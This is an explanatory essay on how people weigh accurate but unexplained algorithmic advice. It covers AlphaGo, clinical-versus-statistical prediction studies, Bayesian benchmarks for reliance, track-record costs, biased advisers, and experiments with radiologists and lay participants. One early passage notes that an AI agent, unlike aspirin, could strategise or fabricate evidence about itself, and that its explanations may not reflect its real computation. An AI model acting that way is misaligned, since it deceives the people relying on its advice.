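# How people and institutions respond to correct algorithmic advice that comes without an explanation

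## What it means for advice to be correct but unexplained

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where no professional would have considered playing, and expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

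Suppose AlphaGo had been advising a professional player instead of playing against Lee, and had recommended move 37 without giving a reason. The player would have received a better move than he could find himself, but it would have looked wrong given everything he had learned. Doctors, loan officers and parole boards face the same difficulty whenever an algorithm predicts better than they do but cannot explain its predictions.

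*Unexplained advice* is a recommendation without reasons that the recipient can follow and check. Advice can come with reasons and still be unexplained in this sense. Brunnermeier (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that a model's explanation of its answer is another output of the model, with no guarantee that it matches the computation behind the answer.

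*Correct advice* is advice that is right more often than the decision-maker would be alone. The same program can therefore give correct advice to an amateur but not to a champion. Because this definition covers a long run of cases, correct advice can still be wrong in a particular case. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul, so anyone choosing between its moves and Lee's would have done well to take AlphaGo's. In the fourth game, though, Lee's move 78 was one that Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. AlphaGo, which at that point estimated its own chance of winning at about 70 percent, replied badly and lost, and a player who always followed the program would have made the same bad reply.

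A person deciding whether to follow advice isn't told whether it is correct. Nothing on the board marked AlphaGo's strange move 37 in game two as good or its reply in game four as bad. Hindsight doesn't always settle how much a move mattered, either. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive, while An Younggil, a professional player who reviewed the game, thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame.

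### What a person can check

Someone who receives a recommendation can examine the answer itself, the reasons for it, the adviser's track record, and the adviser's interests. Without the reasons, they can examine only the other three, which are not always available.

*Verification* is checking one recommendation before acting on it, by redoing the work, testing the reasons or checking a proof. Some answers are easy to verify however they were produced. Anyone can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Brunnermeier notes that checking an answer typically takes far less work than finding it. He adds that AI now produces answers so easily, and in such numbers, that checking them all becomes the bottleneck. Most advice about the future cannot be verified at all. For example, a parole board cannot test on the day of the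 hearing whether a prisoner will reoffend.

A *track record* is a scored history of an adviser's past recommendations against what happened. A good one can be strong grounds for following advice that no one can explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for seven decades based on clinical observation and statistics before anyone had a good account of how it works. The explanation found in 1971 did not change how they prescribed it. Brunnermeier, who gives this example, notes that it depends on aspirin having stable effects and not adapting, strategising or fabricating evidence about itself. An AI agent's behaviour can change with its prompts, its retraining and the setting in which it runs, so its past record may no longer apply. Even a current record only measures average performance and does not show whether today's recommendation is one of the bad ones.

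A *vested interest* is a stake in income, authority or status that depends on whether people follow the advice. The company selling a diagnostic program has one, and so does the specialist whose reading of the scan the program would replace. A stake is a reason to check the answer and the record more carefully, whichever side the holder is on, but it does not show that the holder is wrong. Hassabis has a stake in praising AlphaGo's move 37, for example, but AlphaGo did win the game.

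### Missing facts and missing concepts

Economists have long studied advisers who know more than the people they advise. The standard term for this is *asymmetric information*, which means that both parties describe the world in the same way but one has facts the other lacks. For example, two traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because one has seen data the other has not, though both know what a rate rise is and what it would do. If an adviser has such data and says only "sell", her advice is unexplained, but she could explain it in a minute by showing the data.

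Brunnermeier also describes a deeper gap than this one, which he calls *asymmetric understanding*. One party acts on a picture of the world that the other cannot translate into any concepts she has, so showing her everything would not help.

His definition starts from a single party. A party understands something, relative to a question, if adding further correct detail to its model would leave its answer the same. The question fixes a quantity *a*, a set of interventions under which the answer must hold, and a tolerance *ε*. A model *M* then counts as understanding if, for every correct refinement *M′* and every intervention *i* in the set,

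|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)| ≤ *ε*.

Doctors before 1971 pass this test on when to prescribe aspirin, because the discovery that year of how aspirin works did not change the answer. The test can rule a model out but cannot certify it, because the next refinement might change the answer.

Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one can predict how the other will respond, while the other makes systematically wrong predictions even with its best model of the first. Brunnermeier's example is AlphaGo's Move 37. In his account, the asymmetry ended once commentators worked out the logic of the move and could translate it into terms they understood.

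The example fits the definition only loosely, because the definition requires AlphaGo to anticipate Lee, while Brunnermeier points to how well it evaluated the position. Two games later, AlphaGo failed to anticipate Lee's move 78. The distinction matters for anyone taking advice, because to be worth following, an adviser only needs to be good at the problem, which is a different skill from predicting the person.

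A person's inability to understand a recommendation is not evidence that it reflects deep understanding. As Brunnermeier says, an erratic black box understands nothing. Which remedies can work depends on whether information or the decision rule itself is hidden. Disclosure, monitoring and contracts narrow a gap in information. They do much less when the decision rule is hidden, because an auditor can record every internal value of a neural network and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan.

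Brunnermeier presents all this as an adverse scenario for finance and central banking, in a paper marked as a working outline. He calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether humans are any less prone to misalignment and unexplainability than AI. The question is fair, since nobody else can inspect a psychiatrist's sense that a patient will recover either.

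### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing human judgment with formulas long before neural networks were in use. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* made the comparison central to the field. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count combines the facts the same way every time. By 1954, about 20 studies had compared the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the human in all of them, once a statistical error in the one apparent exception is corrected.

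The formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, without weighting the factors. Three prison psychiatrists also judged parolees' prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted the women's grades as well as the equation did, but were less accurate on the men's.

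Grove and his colleagues later gathered every usable study they could find, 136 in all, containing 617 comparisons on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl called a study decisive if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent of predictions right. 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. The 8 had nothing obvious in common, so they are not evidence of a field where human judgement is reliably better. Clinicians' experience and training made little or no difference. In most of the studies the clinician had all the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have all the clinician's information and more.

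*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were, on average, about 10 percent more accurate than clinical judgment. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the method of analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

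In close to half of the 136 studies, the formula only tied with human judges. Grove and Meehl would count the ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That is a reasonable way to tally the results, but a formula that ties is not giving correct advice in the strict sense. The studies also used the methods of their time, which were regression equations, actuarial tables, counts and a little early pattern recognition, so we can't infer from their accuracy how accurate a language model is in 2026.

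These formulas were also not very opaque. A psychiatrist could redo Burgess's count with a pencil, though he could not learn from it why a particular man would reoffend. Grove and Meehl report that most professionals still used their own judgement, and they suggest some unflattering motives. People therefore resisted formulas before there were formulas nobody could read, so opacity cannot fully explain the resistance.

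A crude count can match or beat an expert who knows more. The psychologist Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, attributes this to noise, meaning that people shown the same thing twice give different answers. His evidence is an old finding about clinicians. When researchers fit a simple equation to a clinician's many past predictions, without using the patients' actual outcomes, the equation forecasts those outcomes better than the clinician does.

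An equation fitted to a clinician's judgements can predict outcomes better than the clinician does. Each judgement can be written as *J* = *P* + *e*, where *P* is what the clinician's usual way of weighing the facts would give and *e* is random scatter, unrelated to *P* or to the outcome. The correlation between *J* and the outcome then equals the correlation between *P* and the outcome, multiplied by the square root of *P*'s share of the variance in *J*. If scatter makes up 36 percent of that variance, *P* makes up 64 percent, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. If *P* has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the clinician's actual judgements therefore have a correlation of only 0.40. The fitted equation approximates *P*, so it recovers most of the difference.

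This argument depends on *e* being only random error. Some of it may instead reflect *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the decision-maker has and the algorithm lacks. A counsellor who rates a student lower because his father has just died will seem inconsistent when compared with the equation, but may be right. In the studies that Grove collected, clinicians usually had extra facts and still rarely predicted better than the algorithm, which suggests that the benefit of such knowledge seldom outweighed the noise that came with it.

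Speaking off the cuff at a conference in 2017, Kahneman concluded that algorithms should replace people "whenever possible", and that people should imitate an algorithm where replacement isn't possible. He had in mind a program free of noise. That describes a fixed equation, but not, or not fully, an AI agent whose answers change with the wording of the prompt.

### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is how far a decision follows the advice, whatever the person says about trusting it. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

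weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 200 admissions next week. An algorithm forecasts 300, and she settles on 230. Her weight on advice is (230 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the algorithm had forecast 202 and she had settled on 206, her weight would have been 3.

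The number also doesn't show whether she was wise. If 290 patients arrive, her partial move cut her error from 90 to 60, and adopting the forecast would have cut it to 10. If 210 arrive, staying at 200 would have been best.

Many decisions are between two options, such as whether to operate or wait, or whether to grant or refuse a loan. An *override* is a decision that goes against the algorithm's recommendation. With two options, there are four possible outcomes.

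| | Advice right in this case | Advice wrong in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person follows it** | Right decision | Over-reliance: wrong decision |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance: wrong decision | Right decision |

Counting overrides is not enough to tell good use of advice from bad. Imagine 100 cases in which the algorithm is right 80 times, and two doctors who rely on it equally, each overriding it 30 times. Dr A overrides 22 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, and ends with 66 correct decisions. Dr B overrides 12 right ones and 18 wrong ones, and ends with 86. A doctor who never overrode the algorithm would end with 80.

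People judge over-reliance and under-reliance by outcomes, which nobody knows when deciding. A Go professional who rejected AlphaGo's move 37 would have under-relied on the advice, but he would have had decent grounds given what was known about Go at the time. We can judge whether someone's habit of following or refusing advice is a good one only over a series of cases.

*Algorithm aversion* is preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. One person can show both. The hospital manager might give a forecast a weight of 0.5 when it is labelled as the algorithm's and 0.4 when it is labelled as a colleague's, but still choose her own forecast over the algorithm's when told to pick one.

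## How much weight unexplained advice deserves

The hospital manager gave her algorithm's forecast a weight of 0.3, which may have been too much, too little or about right. To judge it, we need a benchmark, which is the weight that someone reasoning correctly from the same information would have chosen. The benchmark usually comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Applying the rule requires estimates of how often the adviser and the person are right and how far their mistakes overlap, but it doesn't require an explanation from the adviser.

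### When a person and an adviser disagree

Suppose a doctor has to say whether a patient has a fracture. She is right 70 percent of the time, and an algorithm is right 85 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the patients have fractures, and that the doctor and the algorithm are each as accurate on patients with fractures as on patients without them. Assume also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

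The doctor sees a fracture and the algorithm reports none. Exactly one of them is right. The chance that the algorithm is right and the doctor wrong is 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255, and the chance of the reverse is 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105. Given that they disagree, the algorithm is right with probability

0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105) ≈ 0.71.

The doctor should follow the algorithm's advice, but she should be only 71 percent sure it is right, because her own contrary reading is evidence too. When her reading agrees with the algorithm's, the same method gives 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.045), or 93 percent.

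When the decision is yes or no, the doctor can't settle on an answer between hers and the algorithm's. If she is 70 percent sure every time, she should follow the algorithm in every disagreement, and her own reading never changes what happens to the patient. If she overrides it in a quarter of the disagreements to show independence, picking them without regard to who is more likely to be right, her accuracy falls from 85 percent to about 81 percent.

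The answer changes if fractures are rare. If only one patient in ten has a fracture, and the algorithm reports one that the doctor doesn't see, the chance of a fracture is about 21 percent. Whether the doctor should act on that depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed fracture. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) estimate from radiologists' decisions about chest X-rays that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. A doctor who weighs them this way should act on any finding that is more than one-third likely, so she would not act on this one.

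Real doctors are also surer of some cases than others. Suppose our doctor is right 94 percent of the time in the quarter of cases that she finds clear, and 62 percent of the time in the rest, which still averages 70 percent. If the algorithm is 85 percent accurate on both kinds of case, she should keep her own answer in the clear ones and follow the algorithm otherwise. She will then be right in 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.85, or about 87 percent of cases, which is better than either she or the algorithm would do alone. She has to compare her accuracy with the algorithm's in cases like the one in front of her, which only helps if she can tell which cases are clear. If she feels 94 percent sure in cases where she is right 62 percent of the time, she will override the algorithm when it is more likely than she is to be right.

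### When the adviser's accuracy is unknown

So far the doctor has known how accurate the algorithm is. Suppose she knows only that the hospital has bought it, and thinks it equally likely to be 85 percent accurate or no better than a coin flip. Its expected accuracy is then 67.5 percent. If they disagree, the chance that the algorithm is right becomes

(0.675 × 0.30) / (0.675 × 0.30 + 0.325 × 0.70) ≈ 0.47.

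She should keep her own answer. If the algorithm is 85 percent accurate, she is rejecting correct advice and will be right in 70 percent of cases instead of 85 percent. But her reasoning is sound, because she should follow the algorithm only if she thinks it is at least 57 percent likely to be the accurate kind, and nothing she knows supports that. So when a professional rejects advice from a better algorithm, an observer can't conclude that she is biased against algorithms without knowing what she was able to learn about this one.

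A single disagreement is weak evidence about the adviser. An algorithm with 85 percent accuracy would disagree with this doctor in 36 percent of cases, and a coin flip would disagree with her in 50 percent. If she initially thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be 85 percent accurate or no better than a coin, one disagreement should lower her belief that it is accurate from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

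Judging an algorithm by how often it agrees with you goes badly wrong if you overrate yourself. A doctor who believes she is right 70 percent of the time but is really guessing will disagree with any adviser in about half of all cases, however good the adviser is. She would expect the same rate from a coin toss, so she will conclude that the algorithm is worthless. The people who most need good advice can therefore have the most trouble recognising it, unless someone checks the recommendations against what happened.

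### Shared evidence and private information

A doctor and an algorithm that look at the same X-ray will often make the same mistakes, because a blurred image or a misleading shadow can fool both. The table keeps their accuracies at 70 and 85 percent and compares independent errors with overlapping ones. In the overlapping case, which is an invented example, both are wrong on the same X-ray 12 percent of the time.

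| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 59.5% | 67% |
| Only the algorithm right | 25.5% | 18% |
| Only the doctor right | 10.5% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 12% |
| **Chance the algorithm is right when they disagree** | 71% | 86% |
| **Chance they are right when they agree** | 93% | 85% |

When their errors overlap, agreement between the doctor and the algorithm is weaker evidence that they are right. The algorithm's advice mostly repeats what the doctor already saw, and when they agree, the chance that both are right is 85 percent, no better than the algorithm's accuracy on its own. Disagreement should change her mind more than it would if the errors were independent, since she rarely catches the algorithm's mistakes. A doctor who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident after agreement and give her own view too much weight after disagreement.

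The same thing happens with numerical estimates, where weight on advice measures reliance. Suppose the hospital manager's forecasts of weekly admissions typically miss by 40 patients and the algorithm's by 20, and that neither runs systematically high or low. The weight on advice that makes the average squared error smallest is

(*s*² − *rsa*) / (*s*² + *a*² − 2*rsa*),

where *s* is the manager's typical error, *a* is the algorithm's and *r* is the correlation between them. With independent errors (*r* = 0) the best weight is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1, so the manager should simply adopt the forecast. She hasn't become any worse at forecasting, but her estimate no longer contains anything that the algorithm's lacks. By either standard, her actual weight of 0.3 was far too low, if she knew these figures.

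In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) name two main forces that decide whether AI assistance helps. One is how much the adviser adds to what the person already knows. A very accurate adviser can add little if it is right in the cases the person would have got right anyway, and a less accurate one can add more if it is right where the person tends to go wrong.

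Private information, by contrast, gives a person reason to depart from the advice. Agarwal and colleagues describe an opacity on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, whereas without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely. An algorithm that reads only the image can't take the cough into account. A radiologist who knows whether the patient has a cough should adjust the algorithm's prediction by how much that changes the odds for this patient. She has no similar reason to adjust it if she knows nothing relevant beyond what the algorithm uses.

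However, anyone can claim to have private information, and people easily believe they have it. Under the benchmark, a person's extra facts count only to the extent that they improve accuracy.

### What a track record costs

A doctor who doesn't know whether an algorithm is any good can find out by scoring its recommendations. The number she needs to score depends on which levels of accuracy she wants to distinguish.

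Suppose a hospital knows that its doctors are right 70 percent of the time and wants to know whether an algorithm does better. It sets a pass mark so that an algorithm with only 70 percent accuracy would pass by luck at most 5 percent of the time, and one with 85 percent accuracy would pass 80 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. The approximate number of cases is

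*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the accuracy to beat and *p*₁ is the accuracy the algorithm is hoped to have. For 70 against 85 percent, *n* is about 50, and the algorithm passes if it gets 41 or more right. For 85 against 90 percent, *n* is about 280. The gap is a third as wide, and the number of cases grows roughly with the square of that. The first choice of an algorithm over unaided judgement may therefore be cheap to test, while a choice between two good algorithms is expensive.

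The figure of 50 also applies only if the doctors' own accuracy is already known, which it seldom is. If the hospital has to measure the accuracy of both the doctors and the algorithm on the same patients, only the cases where they disagree help show which is more accurate. The hospital then needs about 95 patients, if the two make errors independently.

The 5 percent significance level is a stricter standard than someone needs when only deciding whether to follow an algorithm. The doctor initially thought the algorithm was equally likely to be accurate or no better than a coin flip. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds that it is accurate by 0.85/0.50, or 1.7, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.3. A single success raises her belief that it is accurate from 50 percent to 63 percent, which is just enough to make following it the better bet. Eight successes and two failures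 would raise it to 86 percent. A hospital that must defend its purchase to a regulator needs more evidence than she does.

A clinic that scores ten recommendations every working day reaches 50 in a week and 280 in under six weeks. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year needs more than six years to reach 50 and 35 years to reach 280. A company that considers one large merger a year would need 50 years for the easier comparison, and both the company and the algorithm would change in that time.

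Rare disasters are hard to rule out even when decisions are made daily. If an adviser has given 300 recommendations without a catastrophic one, the true rate of catastrophic recommendations could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 1 in 100. Accuracy in ordinary cases doesn't show that the advice does more good than harm, because one terrible recommendation may outweigh hundreds of good ones.

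Building a track record also requires finding out the right answer in each case. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Most of the chest conditions that Agarwal and colleagues studied have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for patients they already suspect have the condition. The researchers had to ask five experienced chest radiologists to read the X-rays and histories of all 324 patients, and treated the average of their opinions as the standard. By that method, a track record of 50 cases requires 250 expert readings and measures agreement with experts, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

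### When the adviser has a stake

The calculations so far account for the adviser's accuracy but not its interests. An adviser with a vested interest may know the answer but slant its advice. In their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can convey. Economists call this setting *cheap talk*, because sending a message doesn't itself make the adviser worse off and the recipient can't verify it.

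In the standard example, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the number, but before hearing the advice the recipient thinks every value is equally likely. The recipient wants to choose exactly that number, and the adviser wants the choice to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Both know *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual choice and the one they want.

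A consultant might advise a hospital on what share of a budget to spend on a system that his firm sells. He wants it to spend 10 percentage points more than it should, so *b* = 0.1. If the hospital believed his exact figure, he would add 10 points to the right one. If the hospital knew this and subtracted 10, he would add 20. The hospital therefore can't trust any exact figure he gives, and he can credibly say only which broad range the right figure falls in.

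The ranges have to make lying pointless. Consider a case exactly on the border between two of them. There the consultant must be indifferent between the two messages, so the spending he would like best has to lie midway between the amounts that the two messages lead to. The hospital responds to each message by choosing the middle of the range. It follows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. That limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1, and the largest possible number of distinct messages is

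⌈−1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Ranges that the messages can distinguish | Hospital's typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.1, the consultant can in effect say only "less than 30 percent" or "more than 30 percent", and the hospital spends 15 percent of the budget in the first case and 65 percent in the second. With a bias of 0.25, the hospital spends half the budget whatever he recommends, even though he knows the right answer and would like the spending to rise and fall with it. These are the best cases, and there is always another outcome in which the hospital ignores him and he has no reason to be informative.

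The low ranges are narrower than the high ones. A consultant who profits when clients spend more can be fairly precise when he recommends spending little, because nobody suspects him of understating the amount. This matches the common habit of giving more credit to advice that goes against the adviser's interest.

The model applies to algorithms only with some care. A fixed program doesn't choose its messages based on how the recipient will respond, but the company that trains it or sets its thresholds may, and then the company is the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's sense. If the company has to fix the rule in advance and apply it to everyone, a constant exaggeration does less harm, because users can detect it from a record of outcomes and subtract it. The 1982 model leaves out track records, checking and second advisers, so competing advisers and audits can make advice more informative than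 these figures suggest. The model does show that superior knowledge isn't enough to make an adviser worth listening to. Under its assumptions, a hospital is right to disregard a well-informed vendor whose stake is large enough.

### How much of the gain people capture

Some recent experiments record each person's judgement both with and without the advice, so researchers can compare what people do with what the benchmark recommends. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's health system with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each medical condition but no reasons. Some radiologists read the same patient's X-rays with different information, at least two weeks apart so that they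 would forget the earlier reading.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of its predictions with a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they closed about 18 percent of the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history cut their average distance from the expert standard by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked and were able to use it.

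Simple distrust is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had told the radiologists how well the AI performed and shown them its output for 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16 percent of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate. Randomly assigned bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how ordinary people respond to cruder advice. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is here whatever produces the recommendations.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then saw advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn how often the assistant was right.

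An answer counts as right here if it was on the correct side of 50 percent. By that measure, the participants were right 61.8 percent of the time before the advice and 66.2 percent after it, while the AI was right 76.3 percent of the time. Always copying the AI would have raised their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, but it rose by only 4.4, about 30 percent of the possible gain. They kept their original answer in 78.6 percent of rounds, and 32 of the 377 participants never changed an answer.

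The participants' first judgements agreed with the AI's recommendations in 62.5 percent of rounds. Together with the two accuracy rates, this implies that the AI was right in about 69 percent of the disagreements. By the benchmark, a participant who disagreed with the AI and had no particular reason to be sure about a face should have switched to the AI's answer.

It is harder to say whether any single participant was irrational. As Kovach and colleagues point out, Bayes' rule doesn't give a single answer when nobody has told a person how the recommendations arise. Almost any revision is consistent with some belief about how often the AI would say "over 21" for a face like this one. The exception is people who claim complete certainty, who should not revise at all because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A participant who thought her own judgments were 70 percent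 accurate and the AI's were 67 percent accurate would have been right, given those beliefs, to ignore the AI.

That defence should weaken once people know the AI's accuracy, so the researchers told about half the participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time and beat most humans. They also told this group how accurate it was on people over and under 21, and showed those two figures beside every recommendation. Accuracy after the advice did not differ between this group and the participants who were told nothing, and the pattern of revisions was much the same. When asked afterwards how often the AI was right, the informed group said 68 percent on average and the uninformed group 67 percent. Evidently, a summary of a track record doesn't have the effect that the track record itself has in the benchmark, at least when people never see the cases behind the summary.

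### Where the rest of the gain goes

Some of the loss comes from giving advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation in which a radiologist's final judgement depends on her own reading and on the evidence in the AI's prediction. Both enter as log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. (These weights are on a different scale from weight on advice, so the 0.26 can't be compared directly with the manager's 0.3.)

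Underweighting alone can't explain why the predictions failed to help, though. Someone who adjusts her judgment too little, but in the right direction, is still more accurate than if she hadn't adjusted it. In the study, the AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. On average, the two effects cancelled out.

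In the best-fitting equation, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This can move their estimates in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a condition occurs in 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50 percent, and the AI, which has read the same shadow, puts it at 30 percent. If she has no information that the AI lacks and the AI's probabilities are reliable, she should lower her estimate to 30 percent. But 30 percent is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, it counts in favour of the condition. Giving that evidence full weight would raise her estimate to 79 percent. With the weights the researchers estimated, it rises to 59 percent.

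The radiologists' reports show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas a person following Bayes' rule would have given lower ones. The researchers estimate that treating the two readings as independent implied an adjustment in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and in those cases the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

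Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, airspace opacity, they calculate that radiologists should be involved in about half of cases even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, and should work without the AI in most of those. This conclusion depends on how these radiologists behaved, and if training could stop them from counting the same evidence twice, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI. It also depends on using the expert panel to measure accuracy and on a seven-year-old network, and a better network would change the split.

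The age-guessing experiment found a different distortion, in which participants mostly kept their estimates when the AI agreed with them. Someone who is 70 percent sure that a person is over 21, and hears the AI say "over 21", should move to 87 percent if she treats the AI's evidence as independent. Yet among participants who started above about 62 percent, the average revision was close to zero. This might be justified, because the participant and the AI had seen the same photograph, so the AI's agreement may have added little evidence.

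It doesn't justify how participants responded when the AI contradicted them. Those who were unsure, with first answers between 40 and 50 percent, moved too little when they heard "over 21". Their answers rose by about 8 points on average, while the same calculation gives about 24 points from the middle of that range. Those who were sure, with first answers of 10 percent or below, moved too much if those answers reflected what they believed. Their average rose from 2.5 percent to 31.8 percent, although even from 10 percent the calculation reaches only 23 percent.

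Kovach and colleagues get a better fit from a rule in which people keep their belief if the recommendation agrees with it, and otherwise move part of the way towards 50 percent. This rule captured 91 percent of the predictable variation in average revisions, against 42 percent for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Two of the three authors had helped develop the rule, but they tested it on data held back from the fitting. At the individual level, the Bayesian rule described about a third of participants better than a version of their rule with personal thresholds did.

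Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people also mishandle private information by giving the algorithm's estimate the same weight every time they average it with their own, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this *naïve advice weighting*.

Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts 300 sales every week, which is the best estimate unless something unusual happens. In an ordinary week, the manager's own guess is 240. In another week, she knows that the school next door is closed, which will reduce sales by 100, and she guesses 140. She should forecast 300 in the ordinary week and 200 in the other. If she always splits the difference between her guess and the algorithm's forecast, she forecasts 270 and 220. Her average weight on the advice might look reasonable, but she relies on the algorithm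 too little in the ordinary week and too much when she knows about the closure.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which raised their own prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. A person who does this is using the wrong procedure, rather than showing aversion to algorithms or awe of them. Telling her to trust the algorithm more would improve her predictions in ordinary weeks but worsen them when the school is closed.

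The researchers then tried two remedies. In one experiment, they showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. The manager who sees that school closures aren't on the list can tell that the algorithm didn't use what she knows about them. In another experiment, they steered people towards starting with the algorithm's figure and adjusting it only for what they privately knew, instead of averaging. Error fell by 34 percent, although the algorithm's reasoning was still hidden.

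## Why people reject or accept advice from algorithms

The shop manager who averages her own guess with the algorithm's forecast might do the same with a colleague's forecast. Her habit makes her predictions worse, but it isn't evidence of what she thinks of algorithms. To test whether people treat advice differently because it came from an algorithm, experimenters keep the advice the same and vary something else, such as whether people have seen the algorithm fail or whose judgement they could use instead. The best-known experiments, from 2015 to 2019, used simple statistical models or just labelled the advice as coming from an algorithm.

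### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. One task was to predict how well applicants to a business school would do as students. Before choosing, some participants saw the algorithm's earlier forecasts next to the actual results. Others saw the human's earlier forecasts, both sets, or neither.

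Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm to repeat its errors but imagine that a human could get nearly everything right.

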